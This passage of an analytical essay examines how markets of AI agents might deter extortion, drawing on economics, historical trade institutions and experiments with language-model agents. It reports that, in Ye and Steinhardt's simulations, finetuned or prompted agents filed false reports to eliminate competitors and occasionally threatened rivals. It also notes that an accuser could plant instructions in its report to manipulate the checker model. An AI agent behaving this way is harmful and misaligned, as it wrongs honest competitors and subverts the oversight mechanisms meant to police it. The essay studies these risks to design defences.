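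The service could also make accusers put down a deposit, which they lose if their claim fails. Suppose the deposit is $50, one in five honest claims fails for lack of proof, and 19 out of 20 false claims fail. An honest accuser loses $10 on average and a false one $47.50. But the clinics gain little from complaining, so even a $10 expected loss might deter them. A $15 reward for a successful claim would be worth $12 on average to an honest accuser, enough to cover the expected loss, and only 75 cents to a false one.

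Giving the accuser the whole stake would encourage people to invent claims. It would also let a threatener that expects exposure recover its money by accusing itself first under a second name.

### What AI agents do when they can report one another

Ye and Steinhardt tested whether AI agents would abuse a reporting system, and whether better rules for handling reports could prevent it. They used three simulated environments:

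- In the social media environment, 16 to 64 agents advertised products, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite posts. The rules came from Meta's advertising policies.
- In the chatbot environment, 16 to 64 agents met in pairs to answer the same question, and five simulated users picked the better answer. The rules came from OpenAI's policies.
- In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake that would collapse if they caught too much. The rules came from a United Nations code on responsible fishing.

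Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated each setting with eight random seeds. Half the agents were good and half were bad. Agents could send messages and report others for breaking the rules, and they earned nothing more once the system removed them.

The researchers made bad agents in two ways. They finetuned some on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments, and finetuned matching good agents on good advice and secure code. They prompted other bad agents at three levels of explicitness. At the mildest level, they told the agents to win at any cost. At the next, they hinted that removing competitors would help, and at the last, they told the agents to use reports to remove competitors.

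At first, the system removed any agent that another agent reported. In the social media and chatbot environments, the finetuned bad agents filed many more false reports than the good agents, and the system removed good agents almost as quickly as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told these agents to misuse reports. One wrote that it would report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Agents based on a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly.

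In the fishing environment, the finetuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because removing an agent that overfishes benefits everyone else, whereas any competitor is worth removing in the other two environments. Another possible explanation is that the agents could see each other's catches, which made real violations easy to spot. But agents prompted to win at any cost filed so many false reports that hardly any agents were left after three rounds.

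In rare cases, bad agents also threatened competitors. Some intimidated rivals on social media or asked others to report them, and some in the fishing environment threatened to report competitors as leverage. The researchers give examples but no count, so the experiment shows only that agents can come up with this kind of extortion without being told to.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. The simplest, Naive, is the one described above.

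Under Checked, a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the accused agent's recent actions and the accuser's reason. The system removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation. A false accuser faces no penalty, so it can try again in the next round. Backfire uses the same check but removes the accuser if the model doesn't find a clear violation.

RepVote keeps a reliability score for each reporter instead. If v of its reports have passed the check and f have failed, its score is

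(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

A new reporter therefore starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the accused, and the system runs the check only when this total reaches 2/3. It then updates the scores of everyone who contributed and resets the total to zero. One report from a newcomer is enough to start a check, but it takes several from unreliable reporters.

A reporter can keep a good score under RepVote by mixing false reports with true ones. As long as it files two valid reports for every false one, its score stays at 2/3 or above. EscRepVote makes each further false report more expensive. The first counts k times as much as a valid report, the second 2k times and the third 3k times, so the score is

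(2 + v)/(3 + v + k·f(f + 1)/2)

The researchers used k = 3. A reporter with three false reports and no valid ones has a score of 2/6 (0.33) under RepVote and 2/21 (about 0.10) under EscRepVote. Acting alone, that reporter would need to file two more reports against the same agent to start a check under RepVote, and seven more under EscRepVote. A reporter that files 300 reports could make 100 of them false under RepVote without ending below its starting score, but only nine under EscRepVote.

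The researchers compared the mechanisms in 12 settings, which combined three environments with four kinds of bad agent. They measured how many rule-breakers each mechanism had removed by the time it had removed a given share of rule-abiding agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

| Mechanism | Social media, finetuned agents | Chatbots, finetuned agents | Fishing, finetuned agents | Worst of all 12 settings |
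|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. It also needed less computing for checks than Checked in eight settings, because it ignored some unreliable reports. Backfire came first in five settings, all with bad agents whose prompts encouraged them to abuse reports. These agents file so many false reports that removing false accusers removes most of the bad agents. But Backfire also removes good agents that make an honest mistake or whose correct report the small model wrongly rejects. With finetuned agents in the chatbot environment, Backfire did worse than chance.

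Backfire would be a particularly poor choice for reports of threats. A private threat is often hard to prove, so the clinics would risk losing their own place on the booking service if they reported one. Under EscRepVote, a target that reports a threat and fails to prove it loses only influence and can stay in the market.

Reliability scores could also weaken threats to file false reports. If an agent with a score of 0.10 threatens to report a supplier, and the supplier can see that score, it knows that a single report from the agent won't start a check. The experiment didn't test this, because its agents couldn't see one another's scores.

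Because EscRepVote's penalty keeps growing, any reporter that makes mistakes at a steady rate eventually loses its influence, however honest it is. This drawback would hardly show in 15 rounds. Suppose a security company's reports are wrong 5 percent of the time. Its score falls below a newcomer's at its sixth mistake, after about 120 reports, and is about 0.20 after 1,000 reports. A long-lived record would have to let old mistakes expire or score reporters by their recent error rate.

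### How threats differ from the simulated offences

The rules in these environments covered matters such as misleading advertisements, harmful answers and overfishing, so the scores don't measure how well the mechanisms handle threats. The checker also had unusually good evidence, because it could read the accused agent's recent actions, including its private messages. In an open agent ecosystem, the accused agent's operator may hold the only complete log and has no reason to share it.

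Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that someone could attack the checker. It reads text that both sides have written, so an accuser could hide instructions in its reason for reporting, and an accused agent could hide them in its posts. They also suggest starting with a check that takes little compute and following it with one that takes more. For threats, the first check could verify signatures, which no instructions hidden in the text can override.

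The populations were fixed too, so a removed agent could not return and a discredited reporter could not take a new name. But in an open ecosystem, an operator can get a fresh score of 2/3 by registering again. Reliability scores are also less informative about targets of extortion than about agents that meet every round. The clinics may each file only one report, so their scores would not show whether it was true.

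Finally, every agent was either good or bad, and half were bad, so even a random accusation had a good chance of being right. In the earlier example of a real market, a hundred thousand dealings produce one threat and ten false accusations. Suppose a checker upholds 90 percent of true complaints and 5 percent of false ones. If every target complains, it upholds on average 0.9 true complaints and 0.5 false ones. If only 30 percent of targets complain, it upholds 0.27 true complaints and still 0.5 false ones, so about two in three of the agents it penalizes are innocent. Persuading more targets to complain therefore increases both the chance that a threat is penalized and the share of penalized agents who are guilty.

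## Will other agents actually refuse to deal with a threatener?

Suppose the marketplace where the dental clinics buy their supplies upholds their complaint and publishes it. The stranger turns out to belong to a supplier that also sells surgical gloves for $10 a month less per clinic than any competitor. Purchasing agents in the market can now read that this supplier extorts people, but they all have instructions to keep costs down.

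A clinic that switches suppliers pays the extra $10 itself, but if the threats stop, everyone benefits, including the clinics that kept buying the cheap gloves. The supplier may also retaliate against clinics that switch. If it floods the booking pages of half the customers who leave, at a cost of $200 to each, leaving costs a clinic another $100 on average. The earlier calculations used a fixed figure for how much business an exposed threatener loses. That loss depends on many separate decisions like this one, and every clinic would prefer that others refuse to buy from the threatener.

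Ye and Steinhardt's simulations didn't need agents to refuse to deal with an offender, because their system removed the offender for everyone at once. In an open agent ecosystem there may be nobody who can do that, so each partner would have to stop dealing with the offender separately. A clinic that announces it won't buy from threateners isn't making a threat itself, since a supplier that loses the clinic as a customer is no worse off than if the two had never dealt.

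### Punishing everyone for one agent's offence

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can police itself even when its members keep changing partners and know nothing beyond their own experience. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a version in which members meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma and can't recognize one another. Everyone starts by cooperating, but anyone who meets a defector defects against all later partners. Defection then spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the member who started it, so a patient member who foresees this won't defect first.

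The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so one defection would reach most of a community of a thousand in about ten rounds, and most of a community of a million in about twenty. A mistaken defection spreads just as quickly, the same weakness that Friedman and Resnick found in collective punishment. Glenn Ellison (1994) found a partial remedy, in which everyone starts cooperating again after an occasional random public signal. This works if mistakes are rare enough, but each member must make fewer mistakes in a large population than in a small one.

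A few members who always defect do more damage to cooperation than occasional mistakes do. Wolitzky describes a proof, from his work with Takuo Sugaya, about anonymous populations where each member has a small, independent chance of being a committed defector. If the population is large enough, the average payoff falls almost to the level of mutual defection, however patient the other members are. An ordinary member who defects looks like another committed defector, which hardly changes how the population behaves. An open agent ecosystem will almost certainly contain some operators who are committed to extortion, so it can't rely on this kind of collective punishment.

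Letting members recognize one another doesn't solve the problem if any two of them rarely meet again. Each member would have to keep track of everyone else, and learning about a few others per round is too slow. Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can share their opinions of every other member before they deal. In some models, seeing a partner's most recent action is enough. The purchasing agents need a shared record because their own memories would cover too little of the market.

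A shared record also lets members punish only the offender, which people seem to prefer. In laboratory experiments with anonymous strangers, Camera and Casari found that cooperation could last without formal enforcement, that some ways of monitoring and punishing increased it, and that most subjects punished selectively.

### Why a merchant might shun a cheat

Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, call the threat of exclusion a powerful means of supporting cooperation in small groups whose members can observe one another accurately. The most famous historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could easily have stolen them. The economist Avner Greif studied letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue and argued in papers from 1989 and 1993 that the merchants formed a coalition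 whose members hired agents only from within it and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member.

Greif also explained why a merchant would refuse to hire a cheat who had never harmed him. Suppose stealing a shipment is worth 100 dinars. An agent with a clean record expects to work for 20 more seasons, since another member will hire him when his present job ends. He would lose all of that work if he stole, so a wage of just over 5 dinars a season more than he could earn elsewhere keeps him honest. Nobody else will hire an agent with a bad record, so he has only his present job to lose. If that job will last five seasons, he needs more than 20 dinars extra a season to stay honest. A merchant who cares only about his own profits therefore hires the agent with the clean record.

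This reasoning partly applies to the glove supplier. Once most clinics have left, the supplier has little other business to lose, so a clinic that stayed might ask for a deposit or leave too. This reason gets stronger as more clinics leave. But a merchant protects his goods by not hiring a cheat, whereas a clinic can still be threatened after it stops buying gloves. A self-interested clinic therefore has a reason not to trust the supplier with anything valuable, but may have no reason to stop buying cheap gloves from it.

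The history is in dispute. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) went back to the letters and found no good evidence for a coalition that shunned cheats. In their reading, the traders cared about reputation but also used courts and did business with outsiders. Greif defended his interpretation in the same journal. His model can be right even if he misread the letters. But if Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the best-known example of private exclusion had legal enforcement behind it, which agents dealing across borders may not have.

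### Punishing those who don't punish

A community could also penalize members who let offenders off. Robert Axelrod called a norm of this kind a metanorm, and tested the idea in a simulation in 1986. (Psychologists now use the word more broadly, as *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* does, for any informal rule about how to enforce norms.)

Twenty simulated players had chances to cheat. A player who cheated gained 3 points, and each of the others lost 1. Any player who noticed could punish the cheat, which took 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. The most successful players had the most offspring, which inherited their tendencies to cheat and to punish, with some mutation. Because punishers lost points while everyone shared the benefit, players who left punishment to others did better. The willingness to punish therefore tended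 to fade, and cheating became advantageous again.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, which let players punish anyone they saw letting a cheat go unpunished. The punisher again gave up 2 points to take 9 from the other player. Punishment took hold in all five runs, and cheating became rare. However, José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation in 2005, ran it for much longer and varied its assumptions, and found that cooperation could collapse even with the metanorm.

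For the clinics, a metanorm would mean refusing to deal with any clinic that still buys the supplier's gloves. The United States does something similar with secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign banks for dealing with people it has sanctioned. Agents could enforce such a rule with little effort where purchases are public, as they are on some payment ledgers. But the rule would also penalize a clinic whose agent hadn't yet read the record, and each extra level of punishment adds opportunities for mistakes.

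### When half the market refuses

Suppose the market has 100 clinics. The supplier can serve 40 of them at a time and makes $25 a month from each, or $1,000 in total. It also sends the clinics 16 threats a month, which bring in $720 at the earlier rate of $45 each. With that many threats, others will almost certainly trace at least one. Each time they trace one, some clinics refuse to buy from the supplier for the following month.

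| Clinics that refuse | Customers left | Lost profit on gloves | Gain from threats | Overall effect of making threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | $0 | $720 | +$720 |
| 80 | 20 | $500 | $720 | +$220 |
| 88 | 12 | $700 | $720 | +$20 |
| 89 | 11 | $725 | $720 | −$5 |
| 100 | 0 | $1,000 | $720 | −$280 |

If half the clinics refuse, the supplier loses nothing, because the other half can still buy its whole supply. Threats remain profitable until 89 of the 100 clinics refuse. A smaller boycott would hurt a supplier with spare capacity, but any supplier can replace some of the customers it loses, perhaps at slightly lower prices.

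The clinics would gain from a successful boycott. By the earlier figures, half of all targets pay $100 and a quarter suffer a $200 flood of fake bookings, so a threat costs its target $100 on average. Sixteen threats a month cost the clinics $1,600, or $16 each. But when only 50 clinics refuse, one more refusal wouldn't affect the threats, so each clinic does better to buy the cheap gloves. When exactly 89 refuse, a clinic that leaves the boycott makes threats profitable again, and risks $16 a month to save $10. A boycott with just enough members can therefore last, but a smaller one tends to lose the members it has.

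The clinics could avoid the weak stage by each promising to refuse only if at least 88 others do. If only 60 sign up, nobody pays more for gloves. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles showed in 2010 that this kind of condition can also help punishment to evolve. In older models, a few members who punished every offender lost so much by doing so that they died out before there were enough of them to change anyone's behaviour. In the newer model, members first signal that they are willing to punish, and they punish only if enough others signal too. A lone punisher loses only a little by signalling, and willing punishers prosper in the groups that happen to have enough of them, so punishment can spread even when it starts out rare.

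Their model also assumes that the total burden of punishing an offender falls as more members take part. This is plausible for threats, because each clinic is safer from retaliation when more clinics take part. The supplier can flood one clinic's booking page for $20 as a warning to the others. Flooding 89 pages would cost $1,780, which is more than the supplier earns in a month from gloves and threats together.

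The clinics also have to end the boycott if the supplier stops making threats. Otherwise, threats would be the supplier's only remaining source of income, and it would have no reason to give them up.

### Blocklists and large platforms

Thousands of buyers are unlikely to organize a boycott by exchanging promises. A shared blocklist would make coordination easier. Email providers have used such lists since the late 1990s. An organization collects evidence about which addresses send spam, and a provider's server checks the list whenever a message arrives. The provider doesn't have to investigate each sender or decide whether to refuse it.

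Purchasing agents could check a blocklist in the same way before they compare prices. The list's operator could publish how many buyers subscribe, and activate an entry only once subscribers account for enough of the market to make threats unprofitable. This would give the clinics their 89 participants without any clinic having to act first. Mistakes would also be more serious, because an honest supplier could lose nearly all of its customers at once over one false entry.

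If 90 of the 100 clinics buy through one large marketplace, that marketplace can exclude the supplier with a single decision. But it would lose its commission on the supplier's sales, so it has a commercial reason to act only if the threats would otherwise drive away clinics that earn it more.

Customers can't boycott a threatener that sells nothing, but its suppliers can still refuse to deal with it. In November 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, an American hosting company whose machines controlled much of the world's spam. By most estimates, spam fell by more than half overnight, although it had recovered by the following spring. Payment services may be harder to replace than internet connections. Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods that spammers advertised, and reported in 2011 that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 percent of the advertised drugs,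 replicas and software. Refusals by a few companies like these could have more effect than thousands of refusals by customers.

### Do AI agents act on one another's records?

Several experiments have tested whether records or sanctions change how AI agents treat one another. The four discussed here mostly concern cheating or free-riding, and none included threats. They can show whether agents respond to a partner's past conduct, but not whether agents would give up a good price to avoid an extortionist.

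The broadest comparison comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They told language models to maximize their own points in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less, so each wants to undercut the other.
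- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other whether to share the returns.
- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a fund that benefits them all.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. They made more than 50,000 decisions, first with no mechanism and then under several. Under repetition, the same players met again. Under reputation, players met new partners at random and saw what those partners had done in recent rounds. One version also showed what the partners' earlier partners had done. Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a program that chose an action based on which other players had also handed over theirs. Under contracting, they could agree on payments that depended on what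 each player did. The players proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

Tewolde and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. They then simulated selection by repeatedly increasing the share of models that scored well and reducing the share of those that scored badly.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
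|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation (also earlier partners' records) | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracting, selection favoured models that cooperated. Encouragingly, this shows that the rules of a market can reverse the direction of selection among the same six models. But the researchers couldn't run this calculation for reputation, because players there faced a changing mix of partners rather than a fixed opponent, so the experiment doesn't show whether selection would help or harm a market that relies on public records.

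Reputation did poorly even though, in theory, a sufficiently detailed record can support full cooperation. The models punished bad records, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so an agent gained little by building a good record.

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that records are harder to use than contracts. A contract states the consequences of each action, whereas a reader has to work out what a partner's history implies. The models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58 percent of their explanations for their choices under reputation, and showing them more history made results worse. They also had no way to agree on what counted as justified punishment. An agent that defects against a cheat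 looks like a cheat to anyone who sees only its last move. Tewolde cautions that other versions of each mechanism might rank differently. A record of threats should probably give a short verdict, such as "proven threat, March", and make the full history available to those who want to check it.

The experiment assigned partners at random, so an agent could defect against a cheat but couldn't choose a different partner. It therefore tested punishment more than exclusion. Contracts and mediators, its two most successful mechanisms, could still help with exclusion. An extortionist is unlikely to sign a contract that penalizes extortion, but the clinics could sign one with each other that penalizes any clinic for buying from a supplier on the blocklist. Or they could let a mediator choose their suppliers, with instructions to avoid the threatener only if 89 clinics have delegated the choice. Tewolde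 and colleagues didn't test either arrangement.

### Agents that can cut ties

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system in which agents could choose whom to deal with again. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to keep the connection. It could also gossip about the partner to others, who might then cut their own ties.

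The researchers tested 20 agents based on GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, in three settings. The first was a prisoner's dilemma. The second was a voluntary energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for its members but good for the community. The third was an investment game in which the money an investor gave a trustee doubled, and the trustee could then honour or break a promise about how to split it. The figures below show how often agents cooperated, joined the programme or completed a successful investment, averaged over the last five rounds of five runs.

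| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents with good reputations formed tightly connected groups, and agents with bad ones ended up isolated. Gossip added little beyond what agents learned from their own dealings. In a group of 20, agents soon meet most of the others. Gossip may add more in a large market, where a clinic might never have dealt with a supplier before the supplier's first threat.

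About 90 percent of the gossip in the energy-saving setting was positive. If purchasing agents also prefer to pass on praise, warnings about a threatener will spread slowly unless an operator tells its agents to share them. But nobody in that setting extorted anyone, so there was less to warn about.

RepuNet's results look much better than those for reputation in *CoopEval*, and the freedom to leave may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that Ren and colleagues gave some of RepuNet's agents prosocial preferences from the start, while Tewolde and colleagues told all the agents in *CoopEval* to maximize their own points. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) also notes that RepuNet relies on these altruistic agents. An operator who sells gloves or buys them for clinics is unlikely to deploy agents like these.

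In all three settings, an agent lost little by leaving a bad partner, because it had no reason to expect a worse deal elsewhere. A closer test would let a known threatener offer the best price, and raise the discount until buyers came back.

### Two earlier experiments

The generational experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe comes from *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in pairs, never facing the same partner twice. In each pair, a donor could give up some of its units, and the recipient got twice as many. Donors saw how much the recipient had given in the previous round and how the recipient's earlier partners had behaved. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This continued for ten generations.

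Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations on average, GPT-4o less so, and Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, agents gave away at least 50 percent of their units on average in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population ends up defecting if its initial cooperation is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to confirm this, but such a threshold would resemble the 89 clinics needed for a successful boycott.

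Selection may not have caused the changes. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that a model may simply tend to make a strategy more or less generous each time it rewrites one, and the design can't rule this out. A donor also lost nothing directly by refusing to help, since it kept the units, so refusing was much easier than refusing to buy from the cheapest supplier would be.

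In a second version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14 percent of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents did it in 0.06 percent and became richer on average than they did without the option. Giving agents a way to punish can therefore leave a market worse off if they use it too readily.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained simple agents that didn't use language. (The final version appeared in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.) Eight agents gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison's effect was delayed, so agents had trouble working out its cause. When a taboo was in force, an agent that ate a poisonous berry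 changed colour, and others could zap it. The agents learned first not to zap unmarked agents, then to punish offenders, and then to avoid the berry. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped them further by giving them more practice at punishing.

This experiment removed the two main obstacles to exclusion by making the marks always accurate and rewarding agents for punishing marked ones. Agents gained 15 points for zapping a marked agent but lost 20 for zapping an unmarked one. A marketplace could copy this reward by using a threatener's confiscated stake to refund clinics the extra $10 they pay for gloves elsewhere. However, a $120 stake would cover only twelve clinics for a month, and 89 have to refuse.

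## What stops those who impose sanctions from becoming extortionists?

A booking service that writes "stop threatening clinics or we will close your account" announces a harm that depends on what the recipient does, just as the stranger who wrote to the dental clinics did. Most people would call the service's message a sanction and the stranger's extortion, but anyone who keeps a record of threats needs a rule for telling them apart.

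By the never-dealt test, closing an account isn't a threat, and neither is a clinic's refusal to buy gloves. Confiscating a $120 stake is different, because it leaves the agent $120 worse off than if it had never joined. A blocklist that persuades 89 clinics to leave a supplier also takes away customers the supplier would otherwise have had, but it warns the clinics, which is useful even if the supplier never hears about it. A fine meant only to deter has no use apart from pressure. Under a literal reading of the definition, announcing such a fine is a threat, so anyone who wants a market to have fines has to decide which threats to permit.

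### Four possible tests

One test for telling a sanction from extortion is whether the agent could have declined the rule. A supplier that deposits a stake has accepted the service's terms, whereas the clinics never agreed to anything the stranger proposed. Publishing the rule beforehand lets agents avoid the penalty, but it is a weaker test because a protection racket can also publish its prices.

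A better test is whether the enforcer demands only that the agent stop doing something wrong. "Stop flooding booking pages" takes nothing the agent had a right to, unlike "pay $100". But somebody has to decide what counts as wrong, the same problem that made Wertheimer's moral baseline hard to use in a public record. A short list of offences, such as signed threats and floods of fake bookings, would avoid most disputes about this.

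Keeping penalties proportionate limits how much a corrupt enforcer can demand, since nobody would pay $500 to avoid a $50 penalty. But a proportionate threat can still be extortion, as when someone demands $5 by threatening a small harm.

The last test is whether the enforcer gains from compliance. This test is more workable if it requires only that the enforcer earn the same whether it finds an agent guilty or innocent. A service that keeps the stakes it confiscates would fail. The test can't require that the enforcer gain nothing at all, because every clinic benefits when threats stop.

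| Case | Public rule? | Only stops a wrong? | Proportionate? | No gain for the enforcer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics refuse to buy gloves until the price falls | possibly | no | probably | no |
| A platform removes sellers that also use a rival | usually | no | often not | no |
| An agent says it will flood anyone who floods it | if it says so in advance | yes | roughly | yes, apart from its own safety |
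| A blacklist charges for removal | usually | no, if it demands a fee | depends on the fee | no |

The price boycott fails two of the tests but isn't extortion, because it leaves the supplier where it would have been without those customers. The tests are therefore useful only for harms that go beyond refusing to deal. Even so, competing buyers who agree on what they will pay can break competition law in many countries.

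The platform's demand for exclusivity is harder to classify. If 90 of the 100 clinics buy through it, a seller that loses access loses most of its market. Without the platform, though, those clinics would buy elsewhere, so the never-dealt comparison favours the seller. In April 2021, China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing a dominant position by making merchants choose between its platforms and competitors. Whoever keeps a record of threats should probably leave such cases to competition authorities, unless the platform invents misconduct as a pretext for removing sellers.

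An agent that promises to retaliate against threateners does well on the tests, but can do a lot of damage when it follows through. If an attacker floods the clinics while posing as a supplier, the clinics' agent would retaliate against the supplier. Two agents could also keep retaliating indefinitely if each believes the other started it. The clinics' agent would do better to say that it will report an attack or stop buying from the attacker.

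Charging people to be removed from a list is the case closest to ordinary extortion. In 2018, California's attorney general charged the alleged owners of Mugshots.com with extortion. The website published people's arrest photographs and required a fee to remove them. The photographs were genuine, so keeping accurate records doesn't rule out extortion. UCEPROTECT, an email blocklist, removes addresses for free after seven days without spam but sells faster removal. Even an optional fee gives a list's keeper a reason to list more addresses.

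### Two rules that are too simple

If a service avoided these judgments by penalizing every conditional harm, the clinics couldn't warn the stranger that they would claim its deposit if it flooded their page, because the stranger could report the warning as a threat. Penalties that nobody may announce hardly deter anyone, so the market would have to rely on selection, which works only after there have been victims. The rule would also favour agents that attack without warning. A creditor that mentioned going to court would lose its clean record, but the agent that published the post about Scott Shambaugh would keep its own because it announced nothing in advance.

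Exempting anyone who claims to be an enforcer is just as bad. The stranger could call itself the Booking Integrity Office and describe the $100 as a fine. Complaints against it would no longer count, so it would again earn $45 per threat, or more if some targets took the name seriously.

An exemption should therefore cover penalties imposed through a particular procedure, whoever imposes them. The accused agent must have accepted the rule in advance, someone other than the accuser must decide the case, and neither the accuser's allies nor the judge may receive the money. An enforcer that demands money outside this procedure would be making a threat like any other.

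### A judge with no police

Medieval merchants had to punish cheats without much help from a state. At the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade around 1200, a merchant could cheat a partner and then leave for a city where the fairs' judges had no power. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) showed how a judge who cannot force anyone to pay might still keep traders honest.

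In their model, traders meet a new partner in every round and never meet the same one twice. Two honest partners earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns g, which is more than 1, and the partner loses money. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Traders know nothing about their partners' pasts, so without a judge everyone cheats. The judge, whom Milgrom and colleagues call the law merchant, adds several steps to each round:

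1. **Query.** Each trader can pay Q to ask whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. **Trade.** Both traders choose whether to be honest.
3. **Appeal.** A trader who made a query can complain about being cheated, at a cost of C.
4. **Judgment.** The judge investigates without error and awards J to an honest trader whose partner cheated.
5. **Payment.** The cheat can pay, at a cost of f(J), or refuse. The cost is at least J, because money or goods may lose value on the way.
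6. **Record.** The judge records any judgment that the cheat has not paid.

Traders deal honestly only if both have made a query and neither has an unpaid judgment. This gives them a selfish reason to check the record, since a trader who skips the query can't complain and won't find an honest partner. A purchasing agent offered cheap gloves has no such reason, because it can buy the gloves even if it ignores the supplier's record.

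The arrangement lasts if J is at least C and

(1 − Q)·δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ g − 1

where δ is today's value of earning 1 in the next round. The left side is the value of all future honest trade. If a judgment costs more than this, the cheat will refuse to pay and leave. It also has to cost at least as much as the cheat gained, and the victim has to receive enough to make complaining worthwhile.

In one of their examples, cheating earns 7, a query costs a third of an honest deal's profit, and a complaint costs 3. Half of any payment is lost in transfer. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 therefore gives the victim 3, just enough to cover the complaint. If δ is 0.9, future trade is worth ⅔ × 9 = 6, so the cheat is just willing to pay. Nobody cheats when the system works, so traders pay only for queries.

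As in extortion, a trader can pay to have the law merchant remove its bad record. But the money compensates the victim of a proven wrong, and the judge keeps none of it.

Historians dispute whether the fairs worked like this. Edwards and Ogilvie's *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* concludes that public institutions enforced contracts there. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* also mentions research that casts doubt on whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. As with the Maghribi traders, the model can still be right if the historical account is not.

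The model also offers little protection against a stranger who sells nothing, because they have no future trade to lose and so will refuse to pay any judgment.

### When the judge demands a bribe

Milgrom and colleagues then let the judge be dishonest. Before a trader with a clean record makes a query, the judge can demand a bribe, B, and threaten to tell the trader's partner, falsely, that the trader has an unpaid judgment. The trader has no way to warn others. The judge is also certain to carry out the threat, because otherwise the trader could ignore it.

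Traders can still resist if they expect a judge who has received one bribe to keep demanding more. Paying then lets a trader do business in this round, but the judge will take all its later profits. With no future income to protect, the trader might as well cheat its current partner, which leaves it with g − Q − B. A trader that refuses loses one deal and can trade normally afterwards. Even the smallest bribe isn't worth paying if

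g − Q ≤ (1 − Q)·δ/(1 − δ)

A judge who expects traders to refuse makes no demands, because a refusal costs the judge the fee for that query.

This condition is stricter than the one for honest trade. In the example, the left side is 6.67 and the right side is 6, so a trader would gain by paying any bribe below 0.67 and then cheating. To prevent this, δ would have to rise from 0.9 to about 0.91. The result also depends on what traders expect. Milgrom and colleagues prove that an honest judge is one possible equilibrium, but their proof doesn't settle whether traders would end up in a worse one.

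They did not solve the problem of a trader that bribes the judge to hide a real unpaid judgment. The trader can then cheat its next partner and share the proceeds with the judge. In their preliminary analysis, this appeared to be the hardest kind of corruption to prevent. An honest trader has a reason to refuse extortion, but here the trader and the judge both gain, and the partner who loses doesn't know about the bribe.

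### The keeper of an agent registry

The company that runs a registry of AI agents would be in the judge's position, but with more leverage for extortion. A false entry in the registry could drive customers away for months, whereas a false report in the model spoils only one deal, so refusing to pay a bribe would be much more expensive.

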